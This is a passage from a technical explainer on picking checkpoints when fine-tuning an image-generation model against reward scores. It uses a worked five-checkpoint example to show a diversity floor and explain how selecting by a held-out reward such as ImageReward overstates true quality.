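The usual remedy is to wait a while before stopping and then restore the best saved checkpoint. *KINESYS* (2026), an image-editing method that trains a small LoRA for each task, uses such a rule. It can't stop before step 50, and stops only when a smoothed value has stayed more than 0.3 below its peak for three steps in a row. Waiting uses extra compute but doesn't harm the final model, because the earlier weights are still available.

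### Selecting from five checkpoints

Suppose a developer trains a model on lettering and saves five checkpoints. ImageReward is the held-out reward, with a sampling error of about 0.02, and diversity is shown as a percentage of the base model's. The last column, which the developer can't see, gives the true quality of the images apart from their lettering, on the same scale as ImageReward.

| Step | OCR (trained on) | ImageReward | Diversity | True quality |
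|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 94% | 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 88% | 0.96 |
| 600 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 81% | 0.93 |
| 800 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 66% | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 55% | 0.72 |

A workable rule has three steps.

1. Discard every checkpoint whose diversity is below a floor fixed before training, here 80 percent. This removes steps 800 and 1,000.
2. Among the rest, keep those whose ImageReward is within 0.02 of the best. This leaves steps 400 and 600.
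3. If the training reward measures something valuable in itself, as OCR does, choose the checkpoint where it is highest. If it is only a stand-in for human preference, choose the earliest.

For lettering, the rule selects step 600. Without the diversity floor, it would have selected step 800, where ImageReward is almost as high but the model has lost a third of the base model's diversity.

Even at step 600, ImageReward overstates the true quality by 0.08. Its error grows during training because, in this example, it gives glossy images higher scores and they become more common. The developer never trained on ImageReward, but choosing the checkpoint with the highest ImageReward still favors glossy images, and the true quality was highest at step 400. If the developer then repeats the run with different learning rates and keeps the run with the highest ImageReward, this will tend to select glossier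 models. Selection is a weak form of training on the held-out reward, like best-of-n sampling over checkpoints instead of answers.

Random error has a similar effect. If five checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best score will be about 0.023 too high on average. With 50 checkpoints from ten runs, it will be about 0.045 too high. Gao and colleagues prove a related result for a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If quality and noise have equal variance, on average only half of a candidate's lead over the mean score reflects higher quality.

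Scoring more images reduces the random error but not the extra score the reward model gives to glossy images. The developer therefore needs to check the final model separately, with new prompts and a scorer or human raters that were not used to select it. *KINESYS*, for example, selects checkpoints with one reward model and a dedicated noise sample, tests the selected ones on five new noise samples, and does not use its held-out evaluation models for selection.
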